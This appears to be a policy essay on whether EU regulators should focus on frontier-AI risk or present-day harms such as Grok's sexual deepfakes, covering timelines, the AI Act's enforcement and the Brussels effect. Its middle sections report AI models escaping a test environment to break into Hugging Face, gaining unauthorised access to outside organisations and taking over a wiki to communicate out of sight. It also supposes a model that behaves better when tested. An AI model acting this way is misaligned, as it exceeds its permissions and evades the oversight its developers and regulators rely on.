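Greenblatt's remaining argument is that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. If this is true, early-focused work can be the better choice even when leverage is the same in both scenarios. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 30% and a unit of well-aimed work is worth 1 in either scenario. If early-focused work keeps 70% of its value in the late scenario, its expected value is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. If late-focused work keeps 10% of its value in the early scenario, its expected value is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. Early-focused work is then worth more, even though early arrival is less likely. If it kept only 50% of its value in the late scenario, its expected value would be 0.65, less than that of late-focused work.

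There are good reasons to expect effort to count for somewhat more if AI arrives soon. Forethought notes that urgent research builds up a community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. Delaney points out that people can change plans if they turn out to have more time than they expected, but not if they have less. Levin observes that anyone doing research for the 2040s has to guess who will be building AI and how.

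But the argument leaves out work that has to start early. Delaney makes an exception for community building, which takes years however urgent it becomes, and some treaties may be similar. Someone who spends 2027 on urgent projects and learns in 2028 that AI is further off has lost a year of growth on a long-term project. If that project grows 20% a year, starting it a year late makes it about 17% smaller at any later date. This loss is modest, but it becomes large if people postpone the project every year because AI might arrive in the next one.

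Work aimed at early AI can also do damage if AI arrives late. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that a field that seemed confident of early AI would look silly if it did not come, and would then struggle to get attention for the likelier case. Another reader told Greenblatt that AI companies use short timelines to justify advancing the technology, arguing that the most responsible developer should be in front. Greenblatt did not answer either point directly. He had claimed only that work focused on early AI generally does not cause much harm, and he wants people who do it to watch for harms.

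By contrast, Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that slow research can be useful even if AI arrives soon. A half-finished theory gives future AI researchers something specific to continue, so humans would not have to rely entirely on the AI's judgement about what to study. Commenters objected that the AI might not be trustworthy, that companies with the necessary computing power might not pursue the theory, and that researchers could spend the same hours on problems with existing models. One commenter guessed that short timelines still cut the value of such research by a factor of ten. Nesov's argument shows that work aimed at a later arrival can keep some of its value if AI arrives soon, but a fall to a tenth is about as large as Greenblatt's case requires.

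None of these writers measured how well anything transferred. The transfer claim is plausible for skills and organisations, but doubtful for public campaigns that tie their credibility to a date. In regulation, an official who learns to question a developer about a dangerous model can use that skill in any year, and the procedures she sets up and the court rulings she wins stay in place. A test for hidden abilities may not survive a change in how companies build AI. Slow work can also become useful just in time, as the AI Act's enforcement powers did in 2026. The transfer claim is about projects still unfinished when AI arrives, so it gives no reason to abandon one that is almost complete.

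### What this means for different kinds of regulation

The AI Office evaluator who tests models for loss of control mainly reduces takeover risk. She knows the subject, has legal powers behind her, and does a job that few others do, so she is close to the kind of person Forethought advises to focus on the possibility that AI arrives soon. If effort counts for more in that case, she has a reason to stay in her job, provided her findings influence what developers do.

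Rules on market power, manipulation and fundamental rights mainly affect what society is like if humanity avoids a takeover. The DMA limits what dominant firms can do. The DSA and the proposed Digital Fairness Act deal partly with manipulation, which Forethought would count as damage to a society's ability to reason. A questionnaire about housing benefits helps keep public bodies answerable to the people they make decisions about. On Forethought's account, this work has the most leverage if AI arrives late, when the rules have had time to shape institutions and people are more likely to be in charge.

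The connection to the long-run future is often weak, though. Forethought worries about fewer than 20 people controlling almost all of the world's resources, and an annual report on consumer profiling would do little to prevent that. How the danger varies with AI's arrival date also depends on its source. Taylor estimates that, if the United States comes to dominate, the risk of a coup there is about 22% with AI in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. Her estimate of the overall risk of such extreme control is still about as high for 2045 as for 2027, because she thinks China is more likely to dominate by then. Work to prevent an American coup may therefore achieve more if AI arrives soon. Competition cases that take years would be poorly suited to this, and an inspector who can find out who controls a company's most powerful unreleased model would be more useful.

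An example shows how much the forecast matters to each kind of work. Suppose a month of model evaluation reduces takeover risk three times as much if AI arrives early, and the future is worth 1.4 times as much if AI arrives late. Suppose also that a month spent enforcing existing rules on market power adds two units of value to the future in either scenario, and that the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% if AI arrives early and 85% if it arrives late. The starting amounts are invented, so only the changes across each row are meaningful.

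| Work | Leverage if early | Leverage if late | Value at 30% early | Value at 60% early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating frontier models | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Enforcing market-power rules | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 | 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Drafting new market-power rules that come too late for early AI | 0 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

When the probability that AI arrives early doubles, evaluation becomes about a quarter more valuable and enforcement loses about 6% of its value. Drafting loses more than 40%, mainly because its benefits take time to arrive.

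Some writers doubt that government policy has much leverage if AI arrives early. Before the AI Act became law, simeon_c (2022), in *AGI Timelines in Governance*, gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030. Delaney is more optimistic about policy in the United States, which he thinks matters on almost all timelines, but he expects policy in middle powers to matter more on medium and long ones. Greenblatt, one of the clearest advocates of aiming at early arrival, still sees some use in work on present-day harms. He has suggested that people worried about catastrophic AI consider AI policy jobs at child-safety groups such as Fairplay and Common Sense, where they could do useful work directly, depending on the role, or gain experience and contacts.

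Regulation can also change when AI arrives, which the leverage model treats as fixed. In Forethought's table, the future looks better if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2027, partly because AI that takes until 2035 was probably harder to build, so progress after automation would be slower. A law that delayed an easy technology until 2035 would give people the extra years to prepare, but it wouldn't necessarily slow progress after automation. Delay could also prolong other dangers that superintelligence could reduce, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks.

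If the official who splits her week between platforms and AI thinks AI may arrive within three years, the third premise is a reason for her to spend more of that week on frontier models. It is a weaker reason to resign, because she would need months to learn a new job, and the job would have to give her enough extra influence if AI arrived early to make up for that lost time.

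## Whether the EU can influence frontier AI developers

Work on frontier models makes a difference only if it changes what the developers do. The fourth premise of the argument for neglect is that EU regulation mostly doesn't. If so, an AI Office evaluator who discovers that a model hides its abilities from testers would achieve little, because the company could ignore the finding.

### Reasons to expect little influence

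Most of the leading AI developers are American, and the EU cannot order a company in California to slow down. It can set conditions for selling AI in Europe, but a company that dislikes the conditions has several ways to limit their effect. The company can launch elsewhere first, as Meta did with its social network Threads, which reached the EU in December 2023, five months after the American launch. It can add safeguards only for European users. Or it can keep its best model for its own research, which leaves no European product to restrict.

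Even a political ally of the Commission has criticised it for moving slowly. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, called the Commission's working methods unsuited to fast-changing developments. Voss also said that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk also summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which found that the Commission had yet to decide whether to regulate more strictly. Stricter regulation could harm Europe economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow.

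The AI Office is also small. Its safety unit had about 40 people in October 2026, a few more than when its enforcement powers began. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares it with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), which had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. The AI Office can hire outside experts to test models, but few people are qualified to evaluate a frontier model, and AI companies want to hire them too.

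### Market access and fines

The EU's main source of power is its market. As Stan notes, the AI Office's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The office can demand documents, test a model (if necessary with access to its source code) and require the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market.

Christoph also describes a less confrontational route. Before requiring anything, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. EU competition officials often settle cases in a similar way, without formally finding that the company broke the law. This route could suit someone with short timelines, since it would bind the company without years of litigation.

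A company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking its main duties, withholding information or denying access to a model. For Google's parent company Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

Whether such a fine deters a company depends on what compliance would cost it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has a worldwide turnover of €60 billion, so the maximum fine is €1.8 billion. If a safety measure costs €600 million, a company that cares only about money will adopt it if it thinks it otherwise has more than a one in three chance of the maximum fine (600 ÷ 1,800). But if compliance means holding back its best model for six months while a rival takes €3 billion of its business, it would lose less by paying the maximum fine, even if it were certain to be fined.

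The maximum fine is also smaller relative to a fast-growing company's current turnover, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's. If turnover triples in a year, 3% of last year's figure is 1% of this year's. Companies that expect to build transformative AI soon have the most to gain from ignoring a fine, so fines deter least in the scenario that worries people with short timelines.

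Losing the European market would cost the same company €12 billion a year in sales, which is a much stronger threat. But the Commission would also be taking the model away from European businesses and hospitals that rely on it. Companies know this and may doubt that the Commission would do so except after a serious incident.

### The Brussels effect

EU rules can also change what companies do outside Europe. The *Brussels effect*, a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012, is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through market forces rather than treaties. Bradford distinguishes two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies follow EU rules worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several. In the *de jure* form, other governments pass similar rules, often after companies that already comply ask them to impose the same costs on domestic competitors.

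Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels Effect. The market has to be too big for companies to give up, and the regulator has to be able to enforce its rules. The rules have to be stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies would already meet them by complying with other countries' rules. The rules must concern something that cannot easily leave the market, such as consumers, rather than capital, which can. It must also be impractical or costly for companies to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

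The AI Act seems to meet the conditions on market size and strictness, at least compared with American federal law. Enforcement is where it falls short for now. Whether it meets the last condition depends on the rule, and its frontier rules have an advantage here over its rules on ordinary harms.

A company trains a frontier model once and sells it worldwide. If it tests whether the model can help someone make biological weapons to satisfy the AI Office, it also learns how dangerous the model is outside Europe, and if it secures the servers that hold the model's weights, it protects the same weights it uses to serve customers in Asia. Filters and labels are easier to limit to one region. A company could refuse to make sexual deepfakes for users in Europe and still make them for users elsewhere. So the evaluator's work may have more effect outside Europe than the deepfake guidance, even though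 both apply only to the European market.

This advantage disappears if the company does not plan to sell the model in Europe at about the same time as elsewhere. If it releases the model in the United States six months earlier, Americans can use it before anyone has tested it for the EU. If it never releases the model, the EU has no market access to withhold.

Most leading developers have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, but their signatures don't necessarily show the Brussels effect at work. Several had published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, so part of what they promised was already company policy. They also had a reason to sign even if they planned to change little. Christoph notes that the Commission promises signatories more trust, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

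The *de jure* form is less evident. The *New York Times* found that the AI Act, once hailed as a blueprint, had become a cautionary tale. Delays to its rules for high-risk systems and shortages of staff and money have made it a less attractive model for other governments. The US administration opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation, and President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax".

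Other governments may still use what the EU learns without copying its law. Christoph points to an international network of public bodies that is developing shared methods for evaluating AI, with members from the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. If the AI Office worked out a reliable test for hidden abilities, the United Kingdom or Japan could use it within weeks, whereas compliance paperwork would be of little use to them.

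### The Hugging Face break-in

The first serious test of the AI Office's influence came just before it gained its enforcement powers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agent was its own.

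Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. That makes the incident more relevant to AI regulation, because OpenAI failed to contain a dangerous ability it was trying to measure.

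高 reports Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI also notified the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). Both accounts could be true if OpenAI notified the office at about the time it published the post, or if the office kept the report confidential. Either way, Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own, and neither the AI Office nor Parliament had any part in stopping it.

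The break-in also exposed a possible gap in the law. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) think the exemption means the Act does not cover such testing. Herbosch thinks OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report similar ones in future.

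This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the AI Act will help if timelines are short. An AI company that automates its research will do so with its most advanced internal models. If the exemption covers everything those models do before release, the AI Office may have no legal authority over the company during this critical period.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. Accounts differ on when it first used them, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had first done so that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). This fits Mätzler's date of 24 August. The later date of 1 September probably comes from a public statement by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents,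 l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that day.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. The developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model. The AI Office asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

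In May, Christoph had written that sending early requests to all the Code's signatories would establish routine supervision, while waiting for something to go wrong would suggest that the office meant only to react. The office took a middle course, sending its requests quickly, but after several hacking incidents and not to all of the signatories.

It soon had more incidents to ask about. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had also taken over an abandoned German-language wiki and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. Independent security researchers also reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in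 May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

| Incident at OpenAI | Who discovered it | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | Yes |
| Takeover of the German wiki | Outside researchers | Accounts conflict |
| Activity on RubyGems | Outside researchers | None by 18 September |

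The Next Web cites a Commission spokesperson who confirmed receiving a report on the wiki takeover but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. About two weeks later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* listed the takeover among the incidents that OpenAI had not reported. The law requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but does not say clearly how serious an incident must be. The wiki takeover caused no measurable damage, so a company could argue that it did not have to report it. Yet AI agents that find a way to communicate without permission are an obvious warning sign of loss of control, even if they do no damage the first time.

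OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin relays. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) likewise reported that the European Commission had demanded information from both companies. On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the scientists who advise it on AI. They discussed loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and recursive self-improvement.

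In November, the Commission put further questions to the two companies. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These are good questions even for someone who expects transformative AI in 2027, because they concern whether the developers can control their own models. The AI Office asked them within four months of gaining its powers.

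### What has changed at the companies

The most visible change is in what OpenAI discloses. It confirmed the wiki takeover on 5 September and promised a framework for disclosing such cases within weeks. By mid-September, it had disclosed more cases of its models acting in unintended ways and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. Around the same time, the heads of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to do more on safety.

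It is hard to tell how much of this the EU caused. The companies were under pressure from outside researchers who were publishing their findings, current and former employees who had gone public with their worries, and Anthropic's chief executive, who had called on the industry to coordinate. The AI Office probably added to the pressure, since it had just gained the power to fine companies that withhold information. But OpenAI might well have published the same framework without it.

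The companies' record on training data is better evidence, because the EU required something specific that outsiders could check. From August 2025, developers of general-purpose models had to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but for the first year nobody could fine them for not doing so. When the AI Office sent its first requests, many had published only sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv. The legal duty alone had evidently not been enough to change their behaviour. If most of them publish proper summaries over the next year, that would show what enforcement adds.

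There is less evidence on safety practices. The Commission's November questions show that it was still trying to find out what OpenAI and Anthropic had changed. So far, it has mostly asked for information and has not publicly forced a developer to change a model, delay a release or pay a fine. Four months may be too short a time to judge, but it is a large part of the time left if transformative AI arrives in 2027.

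The DSA's record may indicate how the EU would enforce its rules against AI developers. The law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thinks platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening proceedings. At that pace, a case opened against an AI developer today would end in late 2028.

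### Checking what developers claim

The AI Office may be unable to check a company's answers, even if the company answers every question. The advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raise this problem in the November open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety. They want the EU to be able to check, for instance, evaluation results and the use of computing power.

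Different claims by AI companies need different kinds of verification. If a company reports that its model failed 98% of attempts at a dangerous laboratory task, an evaluator with access to the model can repeat the test, try better prompts and check whether the figure is accurate. If the company reports that it uses only a tenth of its computing power for AI that does research on AI, the evaluator can't check this by testing the model. She would need records from the data centres and some assurance that they are complete. Such records could show that a company is automating its research with an unreleased model, which is what people with short timelines most want governments to know.

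According to Uuk, the letter also asks the Commission to back its requests for information with its other powers where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It calls on the EU to support Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for AI, and argues that all these measures would benefit European companies. Pour Demain has also published a report that finds the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These groups campaign for stronger enforcement, so their agreement is not independent evidence that it would work. Their point about verification is still hard to dispute, since outsiders discovered both the wiki takeover and the RubyGems activity before OpenAI told the public about them.

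### If transformative AI arrives in 2027

When advanced AI arrives affects the EU's influence mainly by determining whether officials have time to gain new powers or must rely on their existing ones.

| Action | Could it help if AI arrives in 2027? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ask developers about incidents and safeguards | Yes, within weeks | Developers may give incomplete answers |
| Test a released model | Yes | The AI Office has few qualified people |
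| Make a developer's promises binding | Possibly | The developer has to offer them |
| Restrict a model in the EU | Yes, in an emergency | It stays on sale elsewhere |
| Impose a large fine | Mostly as a threat | Cases can take years |
| Extend the law to unreleased models | Only if legislators hurry | Companies and some governments would resist |
| Employ 160 supervisors | Unlikely | Pour Demain's target date is 2030 |
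| Agree global rules | Unlikely | The US administration opposes them |

Suppose that in March 2027 an employee of an American developer tells the AI Office that the company's newest public model behaves better when it detects a test. The employee can report this through a secure tool that the office launched in August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office asks the company for its test results, and outside experts confirm the problem. The company must then choose between fixing the model and losing European customers. If it retrains the model, it will probably sell the better version everywhere, and the EU will have made people outside Europe safer too.

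Suppose the employee's warning concerns a model that the company uses only for its own research. The AI Office can still ask about it, but the company may answer that the law exempts research before release. A court dispute over this could last longer than the model takes to produce its successor. The warning might still help if the office could share its concerns with governments that have more direct power over the company, or if the company preferred cooperating to fighting in public.

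The fourth premise is therefore mostly right about AI companies' internal work but mostly wrong about the models they sell. Whether EU work is a poor choice also depends on the alternatives. A European official who resigned to lobby Washington would face an administration that rejects the kind of rules she wants, and she would lose the legal right to require answers from OpenAI.

### What a later arrival would allow

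With more time, the EU could close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. Courts could decide how far the research exemption goes, or legislators could amend it. Some members of Parliament have already proposed adding liability rules to the AI Act, which would settle who pays when an AI system causes harm. These changes might not take many years. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to effect, so if the Commission proposed an equally urgent amendment in January 2027, it could apply from September. But the Omnibus mainly postponed duties that companies disliked, and an amendment extending those duties to unreleased models would meet much more opposition.

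International agreement would probably take even longer. Finland and Norway are leading a campaign to set up an international body that would monitor AI safety. Another 20 countries have signed on, and the EU backs the idea. Uuk also relays a *Financial Times* report that the EU is trying again for a global pact now that the Democrats, helped by voters' worries about AI and data centres, have won both chambers of the US Congress. Von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but says it will take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. If transformative AI arrives in the late 2030s, these talks could matter more than anything the AI Office does alone, because an agreement could cover what companies do before they release a model.

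The EU's influence in that later period depends partly on what its officials do now. Christoph thinks that the AI Office's first choices will affect for years how much developers invest in compliance. If companies learn in 2027 that they can send vague answers without consequences, the office will find it harder to get proper ones in 2032, even with four times the staff. Other governments will also have little reason to copy a law that the EU itself does not enforce.

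Some useful work could start now without new law. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, examined how the DSA and the AI Act divide responsibility for ChatGPT. She thinks the main remaining gap is between the two teams of officials, and recommends that they connect their risk assessments. The official who already splits her time between platforms and AI could start on this next week.

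## What preventing present-day harms is worth

The official's guidance on sexual deepfakes could spare people from abuse even if it never makes a frontier model safer. The argument for neglect has to assume, as its fifth premise, that this benefit is small compared with what she could do for the transition to transformative AI instead. Testing that premise requires estimating how much the guidance helps the people it protects and how much work like hers also reduces the chance of a later catastrophe.

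### The scale of one harm

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok on the social network X. A user could reply to a woman's photo with a request to remove her clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that this took only one public reply, whereas abusers previously had to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere else.

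Estimates of what followed differ, mostly because people counted different things. *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* (New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. One AI model picked out the images of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. From this it estimated a total of more than three million sexualised images, including over 23,000 of children. But its count included images of people in underwear or swimwear, and according to AFP, it did not say how many of the images were made without consent.

 

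From 19 February to 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues sampled public Grok conversations and analysed about 50,000 in which the chatbot made an image. Around 3% contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent, which is the closest any of these estimates comes to a count of actual abuse. Some 81% of the targets were feminine-presenting, and 23% were private individuals.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Share |
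|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Nine days around New Year | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including in swimwear | About 65% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | About half |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | People in minimal clothing | Below 10% |
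| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Sexualised images of real people without consent | About 3% |

Only the two middle figures, from AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), measure the same thing at different times. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms, attributes the fall to new safeguards on X. If Grok kept making images at the rate the New York Times found, the fall would mean nearly 200,000 fewer such images a day. Many of those images would have been harmless, but the comparison shows how much a company with a reason to change can do so within two weeks.

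### What the ban can prevent

The EU's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies had about four months to prepare. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). That percentage is more than double the one for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

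The ban does not cover everything that caused the outcry behind it. According to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), it covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. The preamble to the European Union's regulation excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, so the ban would generally not cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, one of the most notorious uses of Grok. The ban also leaves out people who make fakes for private purposes, because the AI Act does not count them as deployers. Those cases are a matter for criminal law.

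The ban covers Grok's own app and website, where the safeguards on X did not solve the problem. AI Forensics reports that users there could still make images far more explicit than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. In a mid-January analysis reported by Euronews (Desmarais, 2026), an overwhelming majority of the Grok content examined showed nudity or sexual activity. A platform law such as the DSA mainly deals with what people share on X, whereas the new ban applies to the tool itself and so can cover images that are never posted.

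Evidence from the United States suggests that abusers may move to other sites. In April 2025, the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. A week later MrDeepfakes, a major site for sharing them, shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies three other forums. It compares each forum's deepfake section with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site that had previously followed a similar trend. If the law and the shutdown had deterred people, activity in the deepfake sections should have fallen below the comparison.

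One forum's deepfake section gained about 737 more posts a week than expected, and a section of 4chan gained about 3,294 more. The researchers read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section and classed 86% as requests for deepfakes, often of girlfriends, wives, colleagues and classmates.

Displacement from MrDeepfakes can't explain all of this. That site averaged about 134 posts a week (48,734 over about seven years), and the first forum's gain alone was over five times that. Better image generators probably caused part of the growth, and the study's comparison wouldn't account for them because they mainly help people make fakes, not other pornography. The rise on the first forum also began before the vote. The data end in September 2025, months before platforms had to have a removal process, and the researchers found no evidence that the forums were taking anything down. The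 study is therefore good evidence that announcing a law doesn't deter people, but weak evidence about the effects of enforcing one.

The EU's approach may do better because it targets the companies that make the tools. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked mentions of "nudification" apps in six Reddit communities and found that mentions of one app declined after a change to terms of service in October 2025. But that is only one app, and its users may have switched to another. People can also avoid any company's safeguards by running a capable image model on a home computer. The ban will probably prevent a lot of casual abuse, which depends on easy access to tools, but much less abuse by determined people.

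### The argument from larger stakes

The case for putting present-day harms second is mainly arithmetic. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom used a conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. On that estimate, cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation, far more than anything an official could achieve by acting on deepfakes.

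The argument holds even without counting future generations, though. Suppose the guidance spares 1,000 people a year from serious abuse, and each case would have taken the equivalent of a tenth of a year of healthy life from its victim. That comes to 100 healthy years, or about two deaths if each takes away 50 years. A year of work against an AI takeover that would kill all eight billion people alive today does as much good if it cuts the risk by one in four billion. If 10,000 people could together cut the risk by one percentage point in a year, each would cut it by one in a million on average, which is worth 8,000 lives. These numbers are invented, but they would have to change a great deal to reverse the result.

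One reply is that people shouldn't let tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes determine their decisions. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet. However little you believe him, he can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Price answers that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that experts give are far from tiny.

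That is right about the disaster but not necessarily about one person's effect on it. A small share in a joint effort is not a Pascal's mugging, any more than one vote in an election is. But a voter can estimate the chance of a tie from past elections, and nobody has comparable data on AI takeovers. An official who leaves her job to lobby for AI safety may increase the risk if she irritates the one legislator who was going to help. She may have some grounds for thinking she would reduce the risk if her supposed effect is one in a million, but she is guessing if it is one in four billion.

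Others object that the argument compares averages, when she needs to know what one more person would add. Even if the next person to work on takeover risk achieved only a hundredth of the average, that work would still come out ahead by 40 to one on the invented figures. The objection is much stronger when she considers an actual job. A newcomer with no access to developers or legislators might have no effect at all, while whoever drafts the guidance might write the sentence that determines whether a safeguard has to work on a company's app as well as on its social network.

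A third reply appeals to duty. The preamble to the European Union's law describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse, and the law now promises people protection from it. Many people think that you may not abandon someone you have undertaken to protect because you calculate that helping strangers would do more good. However, an AI takeover would also kill people who are alive today and have claims on their governments, so duties to existing people are also a reason to work on preventing a takeover. The duty to protect victims of deepfakes also falls on the Commission more than on this official. If a competent successor finishes the guidance, the victims still get the protection they were promised, whereas a government that stopped enforcing the ban altogether would break that promise.

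The premise therefore holds as a comparison of the total stakes, but it gives the official a reason to leave only if she can identify another job where she would probably make a difference.

### How present-day work may reduce later risks

The comparison so far assumes that protecting people now does nothing for the transition. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) give reasons to doubt that in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. An *existential risk factor*, a term they take from Ord, makes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential more likely or harder to respond to, though it may not cause that destruction itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push countries to build or use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen propose that AI already acts as a risk factor, even without AGI, through its effects on power and information.

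The effect of working on a risk factor is the product of two numbers:

cut in catastrophe risk = cut in the chance of the factor × extra risk the factor brings

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI badly weakens public institutions, and that weak institutions raise the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 15%. A programme that lowers the 30% to 29% cuts the overall risk by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If 1,000 people run it, each cuts the risk by one in two million on average. That is half as much as the direct work in the earlier example, in addition to the present-day harm they prevent. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe causal pathways without estimating their strength. If the programme lowered the 30% by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the indirect benefit would be a hundred times smaller.

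One of their more believable pathways concerns the balance of power between governments and technology companies. In 2021, Australia proposed to make platforms pay for news. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, before the two sides reached an agreement. A government that gives way over an ordinary rule will have trouble imposing an emergency one. If the Commission enforces the deepfake ban against a company that resists, both the Commission and other companies will learn something about how to win such a dispute.

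*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and make decisions. As AI replaces people in one role after another, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI companies can ignore its citizens more easily than one funded by taxes on their wages. Each step may look sensible, because a company or country that keeps humans in charge could lose to one that doesn't. People may end up unable to reverse the result.

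The questionnaire that a city must complete before it uses AI to allocate housing benefit bears directly on this process, since it makes the city name the people who will oversee the system. It is a small obstacle to strong economic pressure, because a city can name an overseer who approves 500 decisions a day without reading them. Such rules could slow the process if officials check what the overseers do, and they matter more if AI arrives late enough for the process to be gradual.

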